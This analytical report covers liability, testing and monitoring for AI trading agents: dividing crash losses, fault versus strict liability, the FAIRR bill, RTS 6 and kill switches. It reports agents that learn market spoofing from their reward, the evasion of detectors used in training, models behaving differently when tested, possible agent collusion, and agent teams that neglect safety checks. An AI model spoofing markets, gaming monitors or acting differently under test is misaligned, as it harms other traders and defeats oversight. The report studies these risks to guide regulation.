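Agents can also do harm together without any joint strategy. Markets absorb traders' unrelated mistakes fairly well, because one trader's bad purchase often offsets another's bad sale. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share their errors. Markets may not be able to absorb these shared errors.

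Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of misreading a news report and selling heavily. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five of them sell at once is about 1 in 600. If all ten run the same model and always react identically, the chance that all of them sell is 1 in 10. Each agent is equally reliable in both cases, so a firm that tested only its own agent would notice no difference.

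It is hard to hold anyone responsible for this kind of herding. Each firm really wants to sell, so its orders mislead nobody, and each sale may be well within the firm's limits. Firms usually don't know which models their rivals use, and the supplier may be the only one that knows how many customers depend on the same model. A supplier that saw its agents all sell together in tests and said nothing would be careless in much the same way as Company D. But the traders who lost money would still face the limits on claims for purely financial loss, so quite possibly nobody would have to compensate them.

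### Do groups of agents look after the whole?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that a firm running several agents cannot count on at least one of them to notice when something goes wrong, although neither study involved trading.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while staying under a cost limit, but it couldn't do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the two least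 capable models.

The researchers trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of individuals in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Mythos Preview agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across all five models, these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This figure is correlational and relies on another AI model's reading of the agents' records.

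The results of changing how the team worked are better evidence. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average, and adding a written safety document brought the gain to about 32. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. The study covered only Claude models.

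In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user but shared a resource with the others, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. This arrangement is closer to a market. In the budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when one agent served everybody. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

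Adding a leader to direct the other agents improved the results in that setting. But when agents were placing group orders and bookings, letting only a leader check out did no better than trying again, which fixed about 45% of failed Opus 5 runs. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%. So putting one agent in charge may achieve little if that agent acts before it has the relevant information.

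The clinic setting is relevant to the collective knowledge doctrine, which lets a court pool what a company's employees know. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed these patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so pooling knowledge would have added little. For Sonnet 5, the figure was 47%. If a firm's agents failed in a similar way, investigators would need to know whether the warning signs were spread across agents or one agent had them all and failed to act.

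Both studies measured whether agents dealt with a problem, and neither examined legal responsibility. But they give a firm with several trading agents good reason to put one person in charge of the agents' combined orders and to test the agents together, which Citigroup failed to do with its trading systems. Rival firms can't easily use the same solution, because appointing a joint leader for their agents might be an agreement that competition law forbids.

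### Why the causal contributions add up to more than the loss

In the running case, suppose investigators have saved copies of all three agents and a market simulator that every party accepts. That is a generous assumption, given the long dispute over Sarao's effect on the flash crash. The investigators replay the six minutes with each combination of agents, and without any of them the price does not fall.

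| Agents in the market | Price fall |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5% |
| B alone | 0.3% |
| U alone | 0% |
| A and B | 3.0% |
| A and U | 0.8% |
| B and U | 0.4% |
| A, B and U | 4.0% |

Courts usually begin with but-for causation, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Without A's agent, the price would have fallen 0.4% instead of 4.0%, so A made a difference of 3.6 percentage points. By the same calculation, B made a difference of 3.2 points and U 1.0.

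These contributions add up to 7.8 points, almost twice the actual fall, because the joint effects are counted more than once. Most of the fall happened only because A's and B's agents were both there, so removing either one prevents most of it, and that part is counted in full for each. Measuring each agent alone gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to only 0.8 points and leave 3.2 unexplained.

The but-for test can also miss a cause. If A's agent and B's agent could each have produced the whole 4% fall alone, removing one would change nothing, so neither would count as a but-for cause. Courts usually avoid this result by asking whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm or would have been enough to cause it alone.

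The replays also matter for what A and B could have foreseen. Even if Firm A had tested its agent alone in a perfect simulator, it would have found a fall of only half a percent. To discover the danger, it would have had to test two copies of D's model together. D was better placed to run that test because it had supplied both copies.

### Dividing the fall with the Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for dividing what a group produces together. It works for losses as well as gains. If the agents entered the market one at a time, each would add some amount to the fall when it arrived. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders of arrival.

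| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | U adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, U | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| A, U, B | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| B, A, U | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B, U, A | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| U, A, B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| U, B, A | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 1.95 | 1.65 | 0.40 |

In general, if *v*(S) is the fall caused by a group of agents S and there are *n* agents in all, the Shapley value of agent *i* is the sum, over every group S that doesn't include *i*, of

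[|S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)]

where |S| is the number of agents in the group and ! means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). For A, this is (1/3 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 2.7) + (1/6 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 3.6) = 1.95.

The three shares add up to exactly 4.0 points. If the $12 million loss was proportional to the fall, each point cost $3 million, so the shares are $5.85 million for A, $4.95 million for B and $1.2 million for U.

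Shapley proved that only his method meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, agents with identical effects must get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference must get nothing. An agent's share of two losses combined must also equal the sum of its shares of each loss. These conditions are attractive for dividing a loss fairly, but no law requires courts to adopt them.

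This method requires seven replays for three agents and 1,023 for ten. When there are many agents, investigators could instead estimate the shares from a random sample of arrival orders.

### Who should pay the $12 million?

Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer who contributed to an indivisible harm owes the victims the whole amount. If A and B were both liable, the traders could collect all $12 million from A, and A could then try to recover B's share from B. If B had gone bankrupt, A would bear the entire loss. This is harsh on A, but otherwise the innocent traders would lose B's share. Many US states have limited the rule. California still applies it to economic losses, and English law generally lets victims collect in full from any one wrongdoer.

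Market-share liability divides a loss according to how much of a product each defendant sold. The California Supreme Court adopted it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) because women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken couldn't tell which company had made it. The closest equivalent here is each party's share of the three agents' sell orders, which gives A $6 million, B $4.5 million and U $1.5 million. These amounts are close to the Shapley shares, but only because of the numbers in this example. In other cases, an agent with a small share of the orders could set off a large fall. The court's reason for the rule also doesn't apply here, because the exchange's records identify whose agent placed every order.

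Division by fault gives a very different result. A court might assign 45% of the blame to B for ignoring two alerts, 35% to D for keeping quiet about its tests, 10% each to A and K for weaknesses in their monitoring, and none to U. These percentages are invented, and another court could reasonably choose others.

| Method | A | B | U | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $5.85 million | $4.95 million | $1.2 million | – | – |
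| Share of the three agents' sell orders | $6 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | – | – |
| Division by fault | $1.2 million | $5.4 million | $0 | $1.2 million | $4.2 million |

The Shapley value gives A the largest share even though A took the most care, and it leaves out K and D because they placed no orders of their own. It measures how much an agent's presence mattered, so it can't determine whether the people behind the agent did anything wrong, or whether U or K should be held responsible for U's agent.

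The causal shares also depend on how the agents are grouped, which replays cannot settle. Suppose a court treats A's and B's agents as a single cause because both run D's model. That model alone causes a 3.0% fall, U's agent alone causes none, and together they cause 4.0%. The Shapley value is now 3.5 percentage points for D's model and 0.5 for U's agent. U's share rises from $1.2 million to $1.5 million, although nothing about the market or U's agent has changed. Investigators must also decide what to compare each agent with. Replacing A's agent with an honest one might give a different result from removing it, and would often be fairer because A was entitled to trade.

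Courts would do best to divide the loss by fault and use causal shares as a check. A party shouldn't usually pay for more of the fall than its conduct helped cause, so U's small effect is a strong argument against making U jointly liable for $12 million. If A and B are both liable to the traders, B should bear more of the cost than A, even though B's causal share is smaller, and both should be able to seek a contribution from D. Whether A should pay anything depends on how well it tested and monitored its agent, unless the law makes firms pay for such losses even when they aren't at fault.

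## Choosing between fault and strict liability

Suppose Firm A tested its agent properly, monitored it closely, and still helped cause the crash. Either A or traders who also did nothing wrong must bear A's part of the $12 million loss. The rule lawmakers choose will also affect how carefully firms test their agents and how much they trade.

### Five possible rules

If an agent places misleading orders that nobody wanted it to place, and other traders lose money as a result, the law could treat the firm that ran the agent in five ways.

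| Rule | What the traders must prove about the firm | Who bears the loss if nobody was careless | Effect on care | Effect on trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent only | Someone there wanted the misleading orders | The traders | No reason to test | Firms run risky agents freely |
| Recklessness | Someone there knew of a serious risk and ignored it | The traders | A reason to act on warnings, but also to avoid receiving them | Much the same |
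| Negligence | The firm took less care than a reasonable firm would | The traders | A reason to take any precaution that a court would expect | Firms ignore the harm that careful trading still causes |
| Presumed fault | Nothing, but the firm escapes if it proves that it took reasonable steps | The traders | The same as negligence, plus a reason to keep good records | Slightly less trading, because proof costs money |
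| Strict liability | Nothing | The firm | A reason to take any precaution that saves more than it costs | Less trading, perhaps too little |

Even under strict liability, traders would have to prove that the orders caused their losses, so the rule wouldn't have settled the argument over whether Sarao's orders did. The law must also define what triggers liability. If a firm had to pay for every loss its trading caused, the mutual fund that sold 75,000 contracts in May 2010 might have owed a very large sum for honest hedging. A workable rule would cover only misleading orders, as the EU's ban on misleading signals does.

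### The decision to test

Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. Testing costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 2%. Expected annual harm falls from $5 million to $1 million, so testing is worth its cost. Whether the firm tests depends on how much of that $4 million saving it receives.

| Rule | Firm's expected yearly cost if it tests | If it doesn't test | Does it test? |
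|---|---|---|---|
| Intent only | $2 million | $0 | No |
| Recklessness, if nobody there knows of the risk | $2 million | $0 | No |
| Negligence or presumed fault, if testing counts as reasonable care | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $3 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, 40% of cases detected | $2.4 million | $2 million | No |
| The same, with damages multiplied by 2.5 | $3 million | $5 million | Yes |

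Everyone notices a flash crash, but a firm pays damages only if investigators trace the harm to it and prove it. If they do so in only 40% of cases, testing saves the firm 40% of $4 million, or $1.6 million, which is less than the test costs. Multiplying damages by 2.5 (1 divided by 0.4) brings the saving back to the full $4 million.

Negligence can make testing worthwhile at a slightly lower detection rate than strict liability can, because a firm that tests escapes all liability under negligence but still pays under strict liability for the accidents that testing doesn't prevent. In this example, testing is worthwhile under strict liability only if investigators detect more than 50% of cases, and under negligence only if they detect more than 40%. But if traders can prove carelessness in only 80% of the detected cases, the threshold under negligence also rises to 50%. Presuming fault avoids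 this problem, because the firm has the test records and must produce them.

The correct multiplier depends on the detection rate, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that rate for learned spoofing. If the true rate were 80%, multiplying damages by 2.5 would charge firms on average for twice the harm they cause.

A recklessness rule can discourage testing, because a firm that tests and finds the pattern must either fix the agent or knowingly run the risk, while a firm that doesn't test can say it didn't know. Fixing the agent may also be expensive. Byrd's steered agents kept only about a third of the profit. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the other side must first prove that the firm suspected something.

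The example also assumes that the firm knows the odds, cares only about its average cost and can pay whatever it owes. It treats the whole $50 million as a loss to society, although much of what some traders lose goes to other traders. If only $20 million were a net loss, testing would save society $1.6 million a year, less than the $2 million it costs. The traders who lost the other $30 million would still have a fair claim to compensation, but making the firm pay it would lead the firm to spend more on testing than society gains from it.

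### Firms that can't pay

A firm with only $20 million can't lose more than that. Its expected liability is $2 million a year without testing and $400,000 with it, so testing again saves it only $1.6 million. Higher damages don't help, because the firm already can't pay the first $50 million.

Yadav (2016) argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that trading firms can easily create risks far larger than they could save for in advance or pay for afterward. Algorithms react to one another within fractions of a second, exchanges are closely linked, and many firms program their software to respond to news in similar ways, so one firm's mistake can spread widely before anyone corrects it.

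She also argues that error is unavoidable. A simple algorithm is predictable but earns little, while a complex one can misread data or meet conditions its programmers never anticipated. In her view, unavoidable error weakens the usual calculation behind deterrence, whether the rule depends on intent, negligence or strict liability.

Her argument about money is the stronger of the two. Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning through an accident that a second check could have prevented. But liability can still be useful when some errors are unavoidable, as long as care makes errors rarer. In the example, testing is worth paying for even though it leaves a 2% chance of disaster. Strict liability would also give a firm a reason to choose a simpler agent whenever a complex one's extra profit didn't cover its extra harm.

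Compulsory insurance is one way to deal with firms that can't pay. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a policy covering the full $50 million would cost about $1 million a year for a tested agent and $5 million for an untested one. Even the firm with $20 million would then save money by testing. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm tested. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the firm has no reason to test.

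An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*, said that underwriters are more likely to offer good terms to firms with documented audits of their models. But flash crashes are too rare for insurers to price the risk well, and if many customers run the same model, they may all claim at once.

In October 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it later withdrew.

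Yadav has suggested a common fund that exchanges and other trading venues would pay into, modeled on US deposit insurance. According to Markets Media, a payout would come first from the reserve of the venue at fault and then from the general reserve, which would encourage venues to monitor one another. The fund would pay victims even if the trading firm went bankrupt. But the venues would bear the cost, so a payout would affect the firm running a dangerous agent only if its exchange supervised the firm more strictly or charged it more.

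### How much trading each rule allows

Suppose the agent earns its firm $2.5 million a year before testing and damages. Under a negligence rule, the firm tests the agent, keeps $500,000 and runs it, even though it still causes $1 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that harm and would lose $500,000, so it switches the agent off. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that a negligence rule makes people careful but doesn't make them consider doing the risky activity less often.

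Strict liability can also stop useful trading. Suppose the agent's quotes save other investors $1 million a year in trading costs. Society now gains a net $500,000 from the agent, but the firm still loses money on it because the firm pays for all the harm and can't collect all the benefit. This is the strongest form of the lost-liquidity objection, and it applies most to market makers, whose main service to others is being available to trade.

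### The FAIRR bill

The clearest attempt at a presumed-fault rule for US markets is in the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (the FAIRR bill), which Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in the U.S. Senate in December 2023. Under the bill, anyone who deployed an AI model, or caused its deployment, would be "deemed to satisfy" any requirement of scienter or negligence in federal securities law for whatever the model did, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the conduct and its outcome. Those steps could include enforcing suitable written policies.

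The bill would also have stopped developers from using contracts to escape liability for design defects that led to securities violations. It would have tripled the maximum civil penalty only for violations involving machine-manipulated media such as deepfakes, so the increase wouldn't have covered fake orders.

Choudhuri's *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* describes the bill as strict liability with an exception for reasonable preventive steps. "Presumed fault" is a better name, because a firm that proved it had taken such steps would not be liable. The exception also weakens Choudhuri's objection that blanket liability would discourage innovation by punishing people who couldn't have foreseen what their AI would do. Those people could avoid liability by proving they had taken reasonable steps, though they would have to pay for their defense.

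The 2023 wording had other problems:

- It covered securities law, and the ban on spoofing in futures is in a different statute. It would therefore have done nothing about the running case, or about Sarao's trading in the E-mini.
- A retail customer who switches on a broker's agent arguably "causes" its deployment. Customer U might have had to prove that U took reasonable steps, although U had no practical way to test anything.
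- It made no exception for crimes. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a jury can't convict on a presumption that shifts the burden of proving intent to the defendant. Prosecutors who relied on the bill's presumption would probably have met the same objection.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on August 6, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicyRisk's summary of it, *FAIRR Act*, describes a different approach to liability. The SEC would have 180 days to write rules requiring brokers, dealers and others to test and monitor their AI, limit its use and keep it under human oversight. The bill would also make clear that using AI doesn't let a firm avoid securities law.

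The summary lists no presumption of scienter (a guilty mind). If the senators dropped it, the new bill would make it easier to punish poor controls, but a manipulation case would still require proof of scienter.

### What could replace scienter

Joseph Hall, the Davis Polk partner who wrote about the "vanishing defendant", wants Congress to act soon. According to Davis Polk's summary of the last article in his five-part series, from July 2026, Hall argues that US securities regulation sorts people and firms into categories that assume humans do the work under human supervision. He wants to avoid repeating the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" that the US tried with crypto. In his article on manipulation, according to Davis Polk, he sees the threat from agents as particularly direct because the law has always assumed an actor who means to mislead.

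Under the 2023 FAIRR bill, a failure to take reasonable steps would substitute for scienter, the missing state of mind. This is one possible answer to the question Hall later raised about what could replace scienter. It is a sensible basis for compensation and civil penalties but a poor one for a fraud conviction, because a careless firm hasn't lied to anyone.

Hall is probably right that this is a job for Congress. The Seventh Circuit relied partly on the intent requirement when it upheld the spoofing law, so judges can't easily remove that requirement for software. A statute would also warn firms in advance. The drawback is that Congress would have hardly any decided cases to learn from.

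Choudhuri prefers a sliding scale, with liability depending on what the AI is for, how predictable the harm is, how much the system does by itself and how closely people supervise it. She would apply strict liability to a company that used autonomous AI to prepare share offering documents without meaningful safeguards, but would require scienter if AI merely helped to draft routine disclosures under close supervision. This approach rewards supervision, but a trading agent falls somewhere between her examples, and a firm would struggle to know beforehand which standard a court would apply.

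*Acting with AI* (2026) sorts cases by how the user and the system interacted. For cases where an agent drifts from its task, it draws on the rules on employees who stray from their jobs and on strict product liability. U's case looks like drift, but neither set of rules would help the other traders much, because product liability rarely covers purely financial loss and an employer can sometimes escape responsibility for an employee who strays.

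### A named person for each agent

The law could instead require somebody to be responsible for every agent. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill from 2026, focuses on access rather than responsibility. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would make platforms give authorized agents the same access as human users, and it mainly concerns agents that shop for consumers.

In futures markets, identifying the person operating an agent is already fairly easy, because CME requires an operator identifier on each electronic order. Deciding what that person should be held responsible for is harder. If they were automatically guilty of whatever the agent did, firms might name a junior employee as the operator.

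US food law shows how a court might limit such a rule. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for a rodent infestation in a company warehouse, although he hadn't intended it. He was guilty because he had the authority to prevent it, and he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. He was fined $250. The rule is tolerable when the penalty is that small, but it would be hard to defend if someone faced years in prison for an agent's spoofing. The UK's senior managers regime is a better model for trading because the regulator must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

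### Matching the sanction to the fault

Much of the disagreement about strict liability comes from treating all sanctions alike. Repaying a trader is very different from sending someone to prison, and the case for requiring fault becomes stronger as the sanction becomes heavier. One reasonable scheme would be:

| Sanction | Fault required | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender of profit | None, if the orders misled others | The extra profit from the misleading orders |
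| Compensation | Presumed, unless the firm proves that it took reasonable steps | The losses that the orders caused |
| Civil penalty | Carelessness, with more for recklessness | Enough to make up for undetected cases |
| Criminal punishment | Intent, or recklessness where the offense allows it | Depends on guilt and harm |

Requiring a firm to surrender its profit from misleading orders is fair even if the firm is blameless, and it can also encourage testing when liability alone wouldn't. Suppose the orders earn the firm an extra $3 million a year, and testing would lead it to stop them. Counting that lost profit, testing now costs the firm $5 million, more than the $4 million it saves, so even strict liability for the crash wouldn't persuade it to test. Other traders are unlikely to sue for the $3 million because each loses only a little. If a regulator reliably takes that money back, testing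 again saves the firm more than it costs.

Compensation is the hardest to decide. Strict liability would protect innocent traders better and would stop firms from running agents that do more harm than good. But many of those who lose money in a flash crash are professional firms that accept some risk of sudden price moves, and the objection that strict liability would reduce liquidity is serious. Presumed fault is probably the better choice for a professional market, though the argument for strict liability is stronger where most of the victims are ordinary savers.

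The multiplier for undetected cases belongs in the civil penalty. In the example, a firm that didn't test would pay $50 million to the traders and $75 million to the government, so the traders would recover their losses without a windfall. A firm that tested and monitored properly would owe no penalty, because it would be unfair to charge a careful firm extra for cases that investigators missed. Insurance should usually cover only the compensation. The FCA already bars UK firms from insuring against its fines.

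Criminal law should keep its fault requirement even though some harmful conduct will then go unpunished. The public takes a conviction to mean that the defendant did something seriously wrong, and a conviction can destroy a trading firm even without a large fine. Lawmakers can deter carelessness with civil penalties, which don't have that effect.

### The five rules in the running case

Suppose a statute applies either fault or strict liability to firms that run agents or supply them to customers, and lets traders recover purely financial losses. Customer U is exempt, so Broker K is responsible for U's agent.

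| Rule | Who would probably compensate the traders |
|---|---|
| Intent only | Nobody |
| Recklessness | Firm B, if someone there understood the alerts |
| Negligence | Firm B, and perhaps Broker K; Firm A only if the traders prove that its testing or monitoring was poor |
| Presumed fault | Firm B and probably Broker K, plus Firm A unless it proves that it took reasonable steps |
| Strict liability | Firm A, Firm B and Broker K |

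Strict liability does not depend on fault, so the causal shares from the replays would be a natural way to divide the damages. A would pay $5.85 million, B $4.95 million and K $1.2 million. Under presumed fault, if A proved it had taken proper care and the others paid only their causal shares, the traders would recover $6.15 million and bear the remaining $5.85 million themselves. A would still give up any extra profit from the misleading orders.

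Because B ignored two alerts, it would find it very hard to prove that it took reasonable steps. It would also face a civil penalty. Company D would pay the traders nothing directly, but A and B could try to recover some of their costs from it. For A, nearly $6 million could depend on whether it tested the agent in a simulated market that reacted to the agent's orders.

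## Testing, monitoring and stopping trading agents

EU rules have required firms to test their trading algorithms since January 2018. But the tests mainly check for malfunctions, so they could miss an agent that has learned to spoof because its reward encourages spoofing.

### What a firm must do before an agent trades

The main requirements are in a European Commission regulation from 2017, known as Regulatory Technical Standard 6 or RTS 6. It covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Before a firm uses a new algorithm or makes a substantial change to an old one, it must:

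- test the algorithm away from live trading
- check that it works with the exchange's systems
- make sure it won't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading
- get approval from someone whom senior management has chosen
- start with preset limits, for example on the number and value of orders

Every year the firm's risk managers must also assess its algorithms, systems and controls in a written report, which senior managers approve. As part of this self-assessment, the firm runs its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

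Company D wouldn't have to do any of this, because it isn't an investment firm. But a firm that buys software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules and must have enough knowledge and documentation to do so. If Firms A and B were in the EU, they would have had good reason to ask D for its test results.

The FCA reviewed ten UK trading firms and reported in August 2025 that some of their self-assessments lacked detail. It also found that some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the people who built it.

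US futures traders have no equivalent of RTS 6. The CFTC proposed detailed testing rules in 2015, withdrew them in 2020, and instead told exchanges to adopt rules that prevent disruption.

### Testing for manipulation that nobody programmed

To test whether an agent misleads other traders, a firm needs a simulated market in which other traders react to the order book and spoofing is profitable. An agent that trades honestly only because it has nothing to gain from spoofing could spoof in a market where it does. Doubling the number of messages only tests whether a system can handle a busy day.

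The firm can then compare how often the agent's large orders trade with how often its small ones do, and run the two replays described earlier, one with an order book that doesn't react and one with cancellation switched off. It should also run several copies of the agent together, since testing A's agent alone would have revealed little of the danger.

The test should use a different detector from any used in training. Kurshan and colleagues describe a simulated spoofer that researchers trained against a spoofing detector. The spoofer eventually had to become an honest market maker to avoid detection. But another agent might find a misleading tactic that the detector doesn't recognize, and would then pass any test that used the same detector.

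A test that finds no spoofing also means little unless it covers many sessions. If an agent spoofs in 1% of sessions, the chance of seeing no spoofing in 300 sessions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A firm that sees none in 300 sessions can therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 1%, which still allows spoofing on two or three days in a trading year.

Even a thorough test may not predict what an agent does in a live market. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

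### Limits and alarms during trading

Once an agent is trading, several controls can block its orders, warn somebody or stop it.

| Control | What triggers it | Would learned spoofing trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | An order too far from the market price | Rarely, because the orders are near the market |
| Size limit | An order that is too large | Only if the firm sets the limit low enough |
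| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations | Perhaps |
| Repetition limit | A strategy that has run a set number of times | Perhaps |
| Manipulation surveillance | A suspicious pattern, such as large orders that almost never trade | Yes, if the detector recognizes the pattern |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or a preset condition | Only if an alarm or a person detects the problem |
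| Exchange circuit breaker | A price that moves too far or too fast | Only after the price has moved |

RTS 6 requires firms to have all of these except the circuit breaker, which belongs to the exchange. The US market access rule requires some similar limits for shares. In January 2024 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, began a joint review with national regulators of how firms use limits that block orders before they reach the market. These limits are better at stopping typing errors like Citigroup's than at stopping spoofing that an agent has learned.

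A repetition limit disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on. This may help against spoofing, which usually earns little per round and so depends on repetition. However, when an agent has learned its own strategy, it is hard to decide what counts as one repetition.

Another weakness is that RTS 6 lets firms wait until the next trading day for alerts about possible manipulation, although it requires alerts about disorderly trading within five seconds. A six-minute crash would be over by then, so a firm that wants to stop learned spoofing while it is happening has to do more than the rule requires.

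### Why most manipulation alerts are wrong

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 trading sequences is manipulative. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. These are the results for 100,000 sequences:

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are correct, or about 8%. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are so many honest sequences that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the manipulative ones. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of honest sequences.

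Byrd's detector did better than that in his simulation, but it had to recognize only one hand-written spoofer among simulated traders that were much less varied than real ones.

Shutting an agent down after every alert would cause about 11 mistaken stops for each correct one. It would also often interrupt busy honest agents. If false alerts occur at random, an honest agent has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 sequences without one. On these figures, stopping an agent after a single alert is worthwhile only if letting manipulation continue would cost more than 11 times as much as a mistaken stop. If a mistaken stop costs $10,000 in lost business, letting the manipulation continue would have to cost over $111,000.

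A milder automatic response is easier to justify. The first alert could lower the agent's maximum order size, which would make spoofing harder but let most honest trading continue. Several alerts close together could stop the agent until a person has reviewed its orders.

### Does an alert prove that the firm knew?

In law, having notice usually means knowing about something or having good reason to know. One alert from this detector is 92% likely to be false, so it is poor evidence that anyone knew of manipulation. It does give the firm good reason to look, because it raises the chance of manipulation from 0.1% to about 8% and checking is cheap. At $50 per check, reviewing all 1,089 alerts would cost $54,450, or $605 for each manipulative sequence found. So the fact that most alerts are false doesn't excuse a firm for ignoring them.

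Firm B received two alerts. Two alerts about the same conduct would be 89% likely to be right if the detector's errors were independent, but an honest market maker whose style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. If the chance of a second false alert is 50%, the chance of manipulation after two alerts is only 14%. B's alerts were probably better evidence than this, because they came from the exchange, whose staff may well have looked at the orders before contacting B.

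The alerts' value also depended on what B already knew. If D had disclosed its test results, B would have expected 1 in 10 of its agent's sequences to be manipulative, and a single alert would have been 91% likely to be right. D's silence therefore made the alerts look less serious than they were. This gives B a better argument against D than it seemed to have, though the argument doesn't help much if nobody at B read the alerts.

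### Stopping one agent or the whole market

Under RTS 6, a firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one agent without stopping the rest. EU exchanges must have a kill switch too, for example to remove the orders of a member they have suspended.

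A kill switch can't reverse trades. If a firm stops an agent that has bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares, the firm is left with a risky position that somebody has to manage.

A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone. Trading in a large US company's shares usually pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds. For most of the day, the band extends 5% either side of the shares' recent average price. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes. A circuit breaker works without anyone knowing who caused the fall or why, but some traders have already lost money by the time it starts.

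Stopping many agents at once can make a crash worse. Suppose an order book contains bids for 1,000 contracts, and agents running the same model placed 600 of them. If somebody discovers a fault in the model and every firm uses its kill switch, a person who needs to sell 500 contracts will find bids for only 400. In May 2010, many firms' systems paused automatically, and some customers' shares sold for a cent.

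Pausing the whole market avoids this problem because it stops sellers as well as buyers. If regulators need to shut down many agents at once, it would be safer to pause the market first, remove the agents' orders, and give other traders time to replace those orders.

But market-wide pauses can go wrong. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main index of large companies, and an early close after a 7% fall. The index hit both limits on the first day, and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the scheme. It probably failed partly because traders rushed to sell before the next halt could prevent them from selling.

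### What central banks are doing

Jonathan Hall, the Bank of England policymaker who wants trading managers to answer for their models, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He mentioned herding as a possible risk.

On November 11, 2026, Hall gave a speech listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. This warning is compatible with the statement about how firms were using AI, because it concerns what agents could do.

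In the spring, the Bank of England denied the committee's allegation that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It was already running simulations and working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Part of that work became Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will build a simulated market and compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). They want to learn when the language models make similar decisions, what happens under stress, and which interventions BIS and its partners could use to change the agents' behavior.

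In her June speech, Breeden suggested that work like this project could explore whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch before regulation is ready, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

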